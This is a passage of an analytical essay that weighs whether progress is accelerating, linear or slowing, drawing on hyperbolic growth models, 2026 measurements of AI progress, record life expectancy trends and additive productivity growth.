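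This is a fair challenge to anyone who counts doublings of transistor numbers as progress in human life, but it only compares lives in rich countries. On Roser's figures, the share of the world's children who died fell from 20% in 1950 to 3.4% in 2013, an 83% drop in less time than the grandmother's life. Much of that drop came from vaccines and other methods that rich countries already had. Someone born in a poor country in 1956 could therefore have seen changes as great as Nordmann's grandmother did, even if invention had slowed.

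### More people, more ideas, more people

The second argument for acceleration covers a much longer period. The economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Unlike a field or a plough, an idea can be used by everyone at once. If inventions raise food production and more food means more surviving children, population growth makes further population growth faster.

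One equation describes this loop and the alternatives to it. If y is the size of the population or the economy, its percentage growth rate is s·y^B, where s is a constant and the exponent B determines how the growth rate responds to size.

| B | Shape of growth | Effect on the percentage growth rate when y doubles |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Linear | Halves |
| 0 | Exponential | Stays the same |
| 0.55 | Hyperbolic | Rises by 46% |
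| 1 | Hyperbolic, simplest form | Doubles |

For any B above zero, y reaches infinity at a finite date, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. With B = 1, if the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. With B = 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the last, so y still reaches infinity, but later. At any moment on the curve, the growth rate is 1 / (B × the number of years left).

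In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this equation to two thousand years of world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. With B close to 1, the equation implies that population should have been growing by about 10% a year in late 2016, ten years before that date. The actual rate was about 1%.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer supported the idea with population estimates going back a million years, which showed that the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to population. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a discussion of later work, points out that this fit lasted until a couple of centuries ago. After that, people who became richer stopped having more children. The change began in the richer countries, and the world population growth rate kept rising until around 1960, when it levelled off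 and then fell.

David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the equation to the value of everything the world produces instead of to population. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses estimates back to 10,000 BCE and adds random shocks, so that an epidemic in one century can delay growth in the next. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and got a median date for the explosion of 2047. Under the model, the chance that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10^69.

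Roodman treats the result as a warning that growth is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and does not believe that output will become infinite. He sees AI as the most likely cause of a new acceleration, but thinks collapse is also possible. The odds of 1 in 10^69 assume that the model is right, which is far less certain than those odds imply. Recent growth already fits the model poorly. Leaving the shocks aside, an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but world output grew 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period.

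Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed this evidence, doubts that the early data can support any such curve. Most ancient population figures are guesses, and even in the 1970s, estimates of China's current population differed by up to 15%. When he fitted the growth equation to population figures up to 1700, his estimate of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. Since that range includes zero, the figures are compatible with plain exponential growth before industrialisation. Garfinkel thinks history may consist of a few distinct eras, such as foraging, farming and industry, each with its own growth rate. If so, one big acceleration in the past doesn't imply another in the future.

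Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against B = 1, while any value above zero produces an explosion. He also objected that the idea of distinct eras is hard to test, because nobody had specified how far random events could push growth away from the pattern. But he conceded that when he fitted his own model to data up to 1700, the size of the world economy in 1820 was surprisingly high, with a probability of about 0.1. This suggests that the industrial revolution was more than an ordinary fluctuation around a smooth curve. Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes, but says another episode could still come.

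A rough calculation also suggests that economic growth before industrialization was not purely exponential. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would mean about 13,000-fold growth, which is far too much even for data this poor. Growth must have sped up at some point before 1700, although the calculation can't show whether it did so gradually or in jumps.

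The period after 1960 is clearer. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per head in the leading countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while world output accelerated over ten thousand years. He attributes both to the change in family size. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that if new ideas get harder to find, exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. Growth can be faster than exponential only if extra output also leads to more people, which it no longer does.

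World life expectancy has a similar history. Its percentage growth rate rose sharply around 1900, as it would under hyperbolic growth, but stopped rising by about 1950. So the hyperbolic argument plausibly explains why progress was so slow before 1800 and so fast afterwards, but it doesn't fit the past sixty years.

### The speed of AI progress in 2026

AI could restart the loop in which extra output leads to extra researchers, even without population growth. A company can spend its income on computer chips, and AI systems running on those chips can do research. Several measurements from 2026 suggest that AI is now improving faster than before.

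Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, predicted data that the researchers had held back. Three of the four measures of AI ability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length used to double every seven months (about threefold growth a year), but for recent models it doubles about every three and a half months (about tenfold growth a year).

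METR (November 2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed data from the AI company OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Since early 2026 it has fallen about seven times as fast as from 2022 through 2025. A slowdown would be expected under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the computing power used in training. The measurement is valuable because it does not depend on a choice of exam questions. However, it covers only one company's models and one kind of text, and a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in useful work.

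The test closest to Kurzweil's first loop is Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026), which measures how well AI chooses experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by any of 24 human experts on each task. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The study shows AI getting better at part of the work of improving AI, as the loop requires, but it does not measure how much faster a whole laboratory now makes progress.

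Estimates of that speed-up rely on researchers' own impressions. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) cites two estimates, of about twofold and about fourfold, and reports that both sources urge great caution. It also warns that many benchmark problems are simpler than frontier research, so an AI system might solve them but be unable to improve a highly optimised algorithm.

The mathematical problems that AI helped settle in 2026 were clearly hard. In October, AI proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991 (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). That month, AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long certain computations must take (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann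 hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

These proofs show what AI can now do, but they can't be used to calculate a growth rate because mathematical problems have no common unit of difficulty. AI could have solved several famous old problems in the same autumn because its ability jumped suddenly, or because it improved steadily and happened to reach the level they all required at about the same time. The other measurements are better evidence of acceleration, while the proofs show that the gains extend well beyond benchmarks.

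### Exponential effort, linear results

In *The Singularity is not coming*, AI researcher François Chollet (2012) argues that even a self-improving AI would soon slow down. He claims that science advances at a steady pace although the number of scientists grows exponentially. He estimates that this number rose about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years. In his view, early researchers in a field make the best discoveries, and later ones need ever more effort to match them.

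He illustrates this by simulating a field with 100 possible discoveries, which vary randomly in impact and in the effort they require. Each researcher in turn has 100 units of effort and picks the remaining discoveries that give the most total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 units of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet then imagines an AI that gets faster with every discovery, while each discovery matters less than the one before. If the value of discoveries falls exponentially, the AI's progress shrinks towards zero unless its computing resources grow exponentially too.

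Impact falls in the simulation, but not exponentially. If the drop from 801 to 310 had continued at the same rate, the third researcher would have achieved 120, not 246. The result also depends on the assumption that a field contains a fixed number of discoveries. Chollet accepts that if the supply were unlimited, progress would be proportional to effort. He recognises that new fields open up, but assumes that the value of opening them falls exponentially with each one.

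His description of AI as a field of slow, linear progress no longer fits the evidence. His defenders can point out that spending on AI has also grown enormously, so faster results might only reflect larger inputs. *TasteVal* partly answers this objection by comparing results for a given amount of experimental computing power. However, it doesn't count the computing power used to train the model, and eight tasks in AI research are little evidence of whether medical discoveries are also getting easier to make.

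## The case that progress is steady: gains in a straight line

Some researchers think that progress adds about the same amount every decade. Average schooling worldwide has grown this way since 1950. The best-known example is women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at the time, which rose almost in a straight line from 1840 to 2000. This record covers a longer period than the schooling data and stays closer to the frontier of knowledge.

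### A record that rose for 160 years

For each year from 1840 to 2000, *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) identifies the country where women had the highest period life expectancy. The record was a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 and almost 85 in Japan in 2000. A straight line fitted to these records rises by 0.243 years per calendar year, or about 2.4 years a decade, and accounts for 99.2% of their variation (r² = 0.992). The men's record rose more slowly, by 2.2 years a decade, so the gap between the sexes grew from two years to six.

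A single country's gains can be much less steady. American women were about ten years behind the record in 1900, less than one year behind in 1950 and about five years behind in 2000. The record rises by 12 years every half-century, so they must have gained about 21 years in the first half of the century and 8 in the second. Anyone who looked only at the American figures would conclude that progress had slowed by more than half. Oeppen and Vaupel argue that national plateaus generally occur when a country that was catching up gets close to the record or when a leader falls behind. On their account, a plateau in one country doesn't mean that human life expectancy is nearing a limit.

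They also collected the limits that earlier experts had proposed. In 1928, when American life expectancy was about 57, the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach without radical innovations, and calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. Dublin had no data for New Zealand, where non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 years in 1921. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that remaining life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 years without a breakthrough in slowing ageing. Japanese women passed that level in 1996. On average, the limits published between 1928 and 1990 were exceeded five years after publication.

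Japan's official forecasters were cautious too. In 1997 they expected life expectancy for both sexes together to reach 82.95 years in 2050, but it was already close to 85 by 2019. Oeppen and Vaupel instead extended the linear trend, which would take record life expectancy for women to 100 around 2060.

These failures are a good reason to distrust any claim that a ceiling lies just above the current record. They are much weaker evidence that progress follows a straight line, because accelerating or gradually slowing progress would have broken the same limits.

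### New causes, similar pace

Fewer child deaths alone could not have kept record life expectancy rising in a straight line. Figures in *Steep Increase in Best-Practice Cohort Life Expectancy* (Shkolnikov, Jdanov and colleagues, 2011) can be used to calculate how much women's life expectancy would have risen if nobody had died before the age of 15. The gain would have been 11.6 years in Norway, the record-holder in 1870, 2.4 years in Iceland, the record-holder in 1950, and 0.3 years in Japan in 2008. Iceland's 2.4 years equals one decade's progress along the line.

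Record life expectancy kept rising after 1950 because death rates at older ages began to fall. *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* (Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, 2021) reports that an 85-year-old Swedish woman had about a 17% risk of dying within a year in 1950, after little improvement up to then, and a 7% risk in 2018. In 2017, French women aged 70 had the same risk of death as French women aged 60 had in 1967, and Japanese women aged 70 had the same risk as Japanese women aged 56 had in 1967. Before 1950, most of the gain in life expectancy came from fewer deaths among infants, children and young adults, largely because of progress against infectious diseases. Now it comes mainly from progress against chronic diseases after age 65, especially after 80.

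Progress against death in old age accelerated, even though progress in life expectancy at birth did not. According to Shkolnikov and colleagues, a woman of 65 in the record-holding countries could expect to live another 13.0 years in 1870, 16.3 in 1950 and 23.6 in 2008. The gain per decade tripled, from 0.4 years before 1950 to 1.3 after.

Oeppen and Vaupel conclude that falling mortality is a regular stream of progress rather than a series of unrepeatable revolutions. That describes the past reasonably well. Steadily falling death rates in old age can produce a straight line on their own, but nobody has a good explanation for why the gains in old age arrived just as the gains in childhood were running out. No older group is left to take over from the very old, so the line can continue only if death rates at high ages keep falling.

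### One line or several?

Vallin and Meslé (2009), in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, extended the record back to 1750 and checked whether each leader was genuine by comparing it with the second-best country. They reasoned that a real leader is unlikely to be far ahead when many countries are competing. The test flagged Norway in its early decades, New Zealand from the late 1870s to the Second World War, and Japan recently.

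Japan's data proved sound, but Norway had not registered all its deaths, and New Zealand's figures covered a small population of mostly European migrants, who had to be healthy to make the journey. Vallin and Meslé removed all of New Zealand's data and Norway's until 1866. This lowered the early records and made the later rise steeper.

The table gives the slopes from Vallin and Meslé's later paper, *Highest Life Expectancies*. The last row comes from *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, in which Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues updated the record to 2019 and found the same pace as Vallin and Meslé for 1960 to 2009.

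| Period | Gain in the women's record per decade | Main source of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1750–1790 | 0.05 years | None |
| 1790–1885 | 1.2 years | Early successes against famine and infection |
| 1886–1960 | 3.2 years | Immunisation, antibiotics and other results of germ theory |
| 1960–2009 | 2.3 years | Treatment and prevention of heart disease and stroke |
| 2009–2019 | 1.5 years | Fewer deaths at old and very old ages |

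On these figures, progress accelerated around 1790 and 1885, and slowed around 1960 and 2009. Vaupel and colleagues reply that the slope since 1960 is close to the one Oeppen and Vaupel found for the whole period since 1840. That is true, but a single straight line still doesn't fit, because progress was about 40% faster between 1886 and 1960.

The original line's close fit doesn't show that the gains were steady either, because almost any smooth rise over this range would fit a straight line closely. If life expectancy had risen exponentially from 45 to 85 over the same 160 years, a straight line would have fitted it with an r² of 0.993, slightly better than it fits the real record. Yet the gains would have grown from 1.8 years a decade at the start to 3.4 at the end.

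Averaging Shkolnikov and colleagues' yearly records over each decade removes most of the effect of epidemics and lucky years, which makes it easier to compare the pace in different periods. The average was 51.2 years in the 1870s, 57.4 in the 1900s, 68.5 in the 1930s, 76.4 in the 1960s and 83.0 in the 1990s. It therefore rose by 2.1 years per decade in the first thirty-year period, then by 3.7, 2.6 and 2.2 in the next three. This looks more like a stretched S than a straight line, although the pace never doubled from one period to the next.

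The men's record follows a straight line less closely than the women's. It rose by about 2.6 years a decade between 1900 and 1950 but by only 1.5 between 1950 and 2000. This slowdown is why the highest life expectancy for both sexes combined has gained less than 2 years a decade since 1950, and why the case for a straight line relies so heavily on data for women.

### Does choosing the record-holder bias the line?

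The highest of several figures tends to come from a country that had a lucky year or poor records. The more countries there are, the higher the highest figure is likely to be. Shkolnikov and colleagues use data for 8 populations in 1870 and for 24 by the late twentieth century, so their record could have risen somewhat even if nobody had lived longer.

A rough calculation suggests this effect is small. Sanderson and Scherbov (2004), in *Putting Oeppen and Vaupel to Work*, estimated that life expectancy in rich countries recently varied around the common average with a standard deviation of 1.1 years. If the variation is random, going from 8 populations to 24 would raise the expected record by about 0.6 years. Countries probably differed more in the nineteenth century, but even a standard deviation of 5 years would add only about 2.6 years, compared with the record's rise of 33.5 years between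 1870 and 2008.

Adding one country with exceptionally high life expectancy could affect the record more than the number of countries does. Australia's data begin in 1921, and it immediately took the record, which rose from 60.2 years in 1920 to 65.2 in 1922. But Sweden, which had been in the comparison all along, reached 64.1 in 1923, so most of that rise was genuine.

Sanderson and Scherbov also tested whether the straight line depends on using only the country with the record life expectancy. They took 14 countries with high life expectancy and calculated the average for women over the last four decades of the twentieth century. That average also rose in a nearly straight line, by 2.1 years a decade, compared with 2.2 for the record. This is good evidence that steady progress was widespread in that period. However, the sample is biased towards success, because they chose countries that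 had done well and left out the former Warsaw Pact, where political and economic upheaval could have affected mortality.

The recent record also depends on which populations are eligible. Women in Hong Kong have had a higher life expectancy than women in Japan since 2013. Vaupel and colleagues exclude Hong Kong because it is not a country, and Vallin and Meslé add that it is almost entirely a single city, so comparing it with places that mix towns and countryside is unfair. Both reasons are sensible, but a similar objection applies to Iceland, which has fewer people than many cities and is accepted as the record-holder in many years.

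### Counting by year of birth

Progress looks faster when demographers follow generations instead of calendar years. Shkolnikov and colleagues calculated the highest cohort life expectancy for women born in each year from 1870 to 1920, nearly all of whom had died by the time of the study. It rose from 53.7 years to 73.6, and the best-fitting line rises 4.3 years a decade. The record by calendar year rose 2.8 years a decade between 1870 and 2008. That is more than Oeppen and Vaupel's 2.4, mainly because the series starts thirty years later and leaves out the early New Zealand figures.

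The cohort line is steeper because each generation benefits from improvements throughout its life. A woman born in 1920 was a child before antibiotics were available, but she was in her fifties when treatment for heart disease began to improve quickly. Her extra years therefore come from several decades of progress, not from 1920 alone. In the fitted lines, the gap between cohort and period life expectancy grows from 1.3 years in 1870 to 8.9 in 1920.

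For women born after 1920, Shkolnikov and colleagues had to forecast some of the death rates. They expected women born in 1950 in Switzerland, the leading country, to live 83.8 years on average. This implies a gain of about 3.1 years a decade between the 1930 and 1950 generations, so the cohort line also bends. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) forecast slower gains for people born between 1939 and 2000.

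### The record since 2000

In 2021, Vaupel and colleagues wrote that the trend had continued to the present. Record life expectancy had risen from 46 years in 1840 to just over 87 in 2017, or about 2.3 years a decade. But a slow final decade barely changes an average over 177 years. According to Spijker and colleagues, Japanese women's life expectancy would have reached 90 by 2019 if the old trend had continued, but it was almost three years lower. If the record keeps rising by 1.5 years a decade, as it did from 2009 to 2019, it will be 99.4 years in 2100, some forty years after Oeppen and Vaupel's line would have reached 100.

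One slow decade doesn't prove that the trend has ended. The record also rose slowly between 1960 and 1970, from 75.9 to only 77.3 years, and then gained more than 2 years in the 1970s as deaths from heart disease fell. But the leading countries now have fewer deaths before old age left to prevent than they did then.

Short trends are just as risky to extrapolate when they point upwards. Vallin and Meslé found that life expectancy was rising much faster in South Korea than in Japan, and calculated that Korean women would overtake Japanese women in 2018 if the trends of the previous ten years continued. They also noted that the Korean pace was already slowing. Japan still led in 2019.

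### Straight lines in productivity

If the straight line in life expectancy reflects something general about technology, total factor productivity (TFP), economists' usual proxy for technology, might also grow in a straight line. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that TFP grows by constant amounts, although economists normally assume that it grows exponentially.

Philippon sets American TFP at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was 2.45% growth at first, but after forty years TFP had doubled, so the same increment was only about 1.2%. Economists call this falling percentage a productivity slowdown, but Philippon thinks they are mistaken to assume that TFP ever grew exponentially.

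To test this, he fitted both models to the years 1947–1983 and used them to predict 1984–2019. Both fitted the first period about equally well, but the additive model's forecast was much closer to what happened. Starting from 1 in 1947 and adding 0.0245 a year, TFP reaches 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. If growth were exponential, TFP would multiply by 1.88 again in the second 36 years, reaching 3.5.

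Philippon then made the same comparison for 23 advanced countries from 1890 to 2019. Each forecast used only the data available at the time and gave more weight to recent years, so both models could adapt when the trend changed. The additive model predicted better in every country. The exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger for forecasts ten years ahead.

A later analysis, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), is slightly more cautious. It found that the additive model did better in most of the 23 countries. For the United States, it calculated how the data should change the beliefs of someone who in 1890 was strongly convinced of exponential growth. The data up to 1960 were inconclusive, but by 2022 that person should have given the additive model a probability close to 1. However, this probability compares only those two models, and Jones and colleagues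 say they couldn't reject a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential.

The additive path is not a single straight line either. In the United States, the yearly increment more than tripled between about 1930 and 1950. Using British income per head for earlier periods, Philippon finds two more breaks, one between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. He links such breaks to technologies with very wide uses, such as electricity. Growth therefore accelerated over several centuries, but in a few steps, with linear growth between them. In the euro area, TFP growth has slowed since the late 1990s, even by the additive standard.

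Better schooling may explain some of the straight-line growth in TFP. The series that Philippon mainly uses counts hours worked but doesn't adjust for workers' education, so its TFP includes the effect of better education and isn't a pure measure of invention. Another American series does adjust for the quality of labour, and its TFP shows some slowdown in recent decades even under the additive model.

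Steady additions to TFP can produce growing additions to income, because higher TFP makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment per worker, which raises output further. With the 30% capital share that Philippon assumes, long-run output per hour is proportional to TFP^(1/0.7). When TFP goes from 1 to 2 to 3, output per hour goes from 1 to 2.7 to 4.8, so the second step adds more than the first. Incomes can rise by growing amounts while their percentage growth falls towards zero. The Center for Global Development's *Is The Rate of Global Progress at a Peak?* cites the finding of steady TFP additions as a sign that progress is now at its peak, whereas Philippon sees no slowdown in America.

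The resemblance between TFP and life expectancy is suggestive, but it doesn't show that one steady flow of technology drives both. Any two series that rise in fairly straight lines will be closely correlated, even if they are unrelated. Their turning points are a better test, and they don't match. American TFP began to rise faster around 1930, when the gains in record life expectancy were about to shrink. Around 1960, those gains slowed again, while the additions to American TFP stayed about the same. Record life expectancy also comes from whichever country leads in a given year, which since the 1980s has been Japan, not the United States.

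Constant percentage growth describes neither series well. If record life expectancy for women had kept growing after 1960 at its average percentage rate from 1900 to 1960, it would have reached about 98 years in 2008, but the actual figure was 86.

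## The case that gains are slowing

After 2009, women's record life expectancy rose by only 1.5 years a decade. One slow decade could be bad luck, but some researchers had expected a lasting slowdown long before. The best known is the American demographer S. Jay Olshansky, whose 1990 limit on remaining life expectancy at age 50 was exceeded after only six years. Another prediction he made that year has held up much better.

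### Olshansky's test of "radical life extension"

Forecasters usually estimate how far death rates will fall and then calculate life expectancy. Olshansky worked backwards, calculating how low death rates would have to go for life expectancy to reach a given level. In *How Realistic is a 100 year life*, a discussion hosted by the American Federation for Aging Research, he recalls concluding that gains must slow once most people live long enough to die of ageing itself. He put the likely limit at about 85 years, or 88 for women and 82 for men. Japan, the leading country, was still just short of 85 in 2019.

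Olshansky and three colleagues returned to the question in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024). They examined life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), plus Hong Kong and the United States. They defined "radical life extension" as a gain in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per calendar year, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity website Lifespan.io. That is about three years a decade, roughly what rich countries averaged over the twentieth century.

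The longest-lived populations fell short of the 8.7-year gain the test required. They gained 6.5 years on average after 1990, according to *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, from UIC, Olshansky's university. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains slowed in almost every population studied. South Korea and Hong Kong were the exceptions. Olshansky attributes this to their making most of their large gains only in the past 25 years. In the United States, life expectancy fell for part of the period.

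Gains can fail this test without slowing down. A gain of 6.5 years in 29 is 2.2 years a decade, slightly below the 2.4 years a decade of the straight line that Oeppen and Vaupel fitted to record female life expectancy since 1840. Of the periods that Vallin and Meslé distinguished, only 1886–1960 would have passed. The paper's better evidence for a slowdown is that gains shrank during those 29 years.

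The paper also estimates that, at 2019 death rates, an average of 5.1% of women and 1.8% of men in the ten populations would reach 100. Hong Kong had the highest shares, 12.8% and 4.4%, and the American shares were 3.1% and 1.3%. According to Scimex's *Our lifespans aren't getting much longer*, Olshansky and his colleagues think the shares are unlikely ever to exceed 15% of women and 5% of men unless medicine can markedly slow ageing. The economist Andrew Scott, who took part in the AFAR discussion, agrees that centenarians will remain a minority but thinks the share could be as high as 25%.

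### How far death rates have to fall

According to the Lifespan.io article, Olshansky and his colleagues calculated that death rates would have to fall by 20.3% to raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89, and by 9.5% to raise men's from 82 to 83.

As a rule of thumb, a 10% fall in all adult death rates raises life expectancy by about a year. This is because the risk of dying in middle and old age rises by roughly 10% with each year of age, so after such a fall a 71-year-old would face about the same risk that a 70-year-old faced before. The men's figure fits this rule, but the women's figure is about twice what the rule predicts, so it may exaggerate how hard the next year is to gain.

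By the same rule, now that few children die, gaining 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year would require adult death rates to fall by about 3% a year. They are falling at about half that pace. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019 in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. The risk of dying between the ages of 75 and 84 fell by 1.4% a year for men and 1.6% for women. A fall of 1.5% a year at all adult ages would add about 1.5 years of life expectancy per decade, the same pace at which record life expectancy for women has risen recently.

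The rule also casts doubt on the paper's claim that further gains require death rates to fall faster and faster. As long as the risk of dying rises with age in the same way, a constant percentage fall in death rates is enough for a constant gain in life expectancy.

### What past trends can't rule out

Several biologists accept the data but not the conclusion that large gains are implausible this century. William Mair, who studies ageing at Harvard, points out in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that between 1990 and 2019 nobody was using treatments designed to slow human ageing. Data from those years therefore can't show whether such treatments would work. He notes that worms, flies and mice live longer on restricted diets, though nobody knows whether the same is true of people.

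Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on reversing ageing, complained to Lifespan.io that the paper gives no grounds for calling breakthroughs implausible. Olshansky's position is milder than the paper's title. He describes the limit as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on slowing ageing. The two sides mostly agree that treating one disease at a time will bring diminishing gains. They disagree about the chance of a treatment for ageing itself, and life expectancy figures contain almost no information about that.

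Another objection, from demographers, is that twenty-nine years is a short period. Bonnet and colleagues recall that in the 1960s many experts thought rich countries had exhausted the possible gains, shortly before deaths from heart disease began to fall quickly. *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy* (Jdanov and Jasilionis, 2024), a reply to Olshansky, argues that forecasters should also consider optimistic scenarios based on history and on the regions and groups that live longest. The lull of the 1960s is a good reason not to treat the recent slowdown as permanent, but it doesn't show that another advance as large as the fall in heart disease deaths is coming.

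### The slowdown by year of birth

Period life expectancy can dip for a few years without any generation living shorter lives, so a slowdown in cohort life expectancy would be stronger evidence that gains are slowing. Andrade and colleagues looked for one in 23 high-income countries. They measured earlier progress by the highest cohort life expectancy for women, which rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Had that continued, women born in 1980 in the leading country would live to 100 on average.

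For people born after 1938, part of the calculation has to be a forecast, because too many of them are still alive. Andrade and colleagues used six forecasting methods. One of the best known, Lee–Carter, writes the logarithm of the death rate at age x in year t as a(x) + b(x)·k(t), where a(x) is the average level at that age, k(t) is an index of mortality in the whole population, and b(x) is how strongly mortality at that age responds to the index. The forecaster extends k(t) along its past trend, usually a straight line, so the death rate at each age keeps falling by its own constant percentage. The other methods are more flexible, but they also project past patterns forward, so a cure for cancer or a new pandemic would make all six wrong.

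All six methods forecast a slowdown. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the gain in best-practice life expectancy falls to between 0.22 and 0.29 years per year of birth, a reduction of 37% to 52%. The gain in the median country falls by a similar proportion, and no generation in the study is forecast to reach a life expectancy of 100.

To find out which ages were responsible, Andrade and colleagues divided up the gains in Switzerland, which often had the highest life expectancy in their forecasts. The table gives the years of life expectancy gained per year of birth. The last column assumes that death rates fall twice as fast as forecast.

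| Age at which death rates fell | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000 | Born 1939–2000, faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 60 and over | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

More than half of the slowdown comes from ages under five, and 70% from ages under 20. Everyone in the study has already passed those ages, so most of the slowdown is observed rather than forecast. Doubling the pace of future progress almost doubles the gain from ages 60 and over relative to the earlier generations, but the total still falls well short of 0.52.

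The rest of the slowdown depends on forecasts that could be too pessimistic. Andrade and colleagues checked this by using five of the methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1919 and 1938, whose actual figures are known. Lee–Carter was off by 2.4 years on average, mostly because its forecasts were too low. That error is close in size to the slowdown it predicts, since its forecasts for the next twenty generations fall 3.0 years below the old trend. CP-splines, a smoothing technique, was off by only 0.4 years, and its forecasts for the later generations still fall 2.8 years below the trend. Forecasting error could therefore account for some of the slowdown, but probably not for most of it.

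### Europe after 2011

Child deaths were already rare in Western Europe by 1990, so they can't explain why progress there slowed again two decades later. Steel, Bauer-Staeb and colleagues (2025), in *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021*, used Global Burden of Disease estimates for 16 countries and the four nations of the UK. They fitted two connected straight lines to average life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 and found that the lines fit best when they met at 2011. The table shows the gains in years per decade before and after 2011.

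| Population | 1990–2011 | 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Iceland | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Sweden | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| France | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Italy | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Spain | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| England | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Average of all 20 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Bonnet and colleagues date the slowdown to the mid-2000s. Only Norway avoided it. The exact date matters less than the size of the change, because the method allowed only one turning point and a gradual slowdown would also have produced one.

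Heart disease and stroke were the main immediate cause of the slowdown. Deaths from them kept falling after 2011, but the decline added less to life expectancy than before in every population studied except Greece. Progress against cancer sped up in Norway, Denmark and France but slowed in England.

Steel and colleagues connect this to changes in health risks. Exposure to tobacco smoke fell throughout the period in all 20 populations, while high body weight became more common. Blood pressure and cholesterol had been improving, but around 2011 the improvement slowed or reversed in many countries. Steel and colleagues suggest that government policies on diet, exercise and access to health care helped Norway and a few others keep progressing. That is plausible, but they are comparing 20 populations that differ in many ways, and they concede the patterns are complex. Other proposed causes include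 severe flu winters, widening inequality, and public spending cuts after the 2008 financial crisis.

In regional data, gains slowed the most where life expectancy was low. For each year, Bonnet and colleagues compared the 10% of regions with the highest life expectancy to the 10% with the lowest. The table gives their results, converted from days per year to years per decade.

| Regions | Men, 1992–1999 | Men, 2010–2019 | Women, 1992–1999 | Women, 2010–2019 |
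|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Average | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Lowest tenth | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Bonnet and colleagues describe the pace in the leading regions as remarkably stable and conclude that human life expectancy has not reached its limit. That is a generous reading for women, whose gains in those regions fell by about a quarter. Migration may also exaggerate the leading regions' gains. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd place to first in male life expectancy between 2005 and 2019, when well-paid jobs were concentrating in large cities. If healthy, prosperous people moved in, the region's life expectancy could have risen without anyone living longer. Still, the contrast between the leading regions and the lowest tenth is too large to dismiss.

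### The United States: recovery or new progress?

Life expectancy in the United States barely rose between 2014 and 2024. It was 78.9 years in 2014 and 78.8 in 2019, according to the US National Center for Health Statistics. The pandemic lowered it to 76.4 in 2021, and by 2024 it had recovered to 79.0, about a month higher than in 2014.

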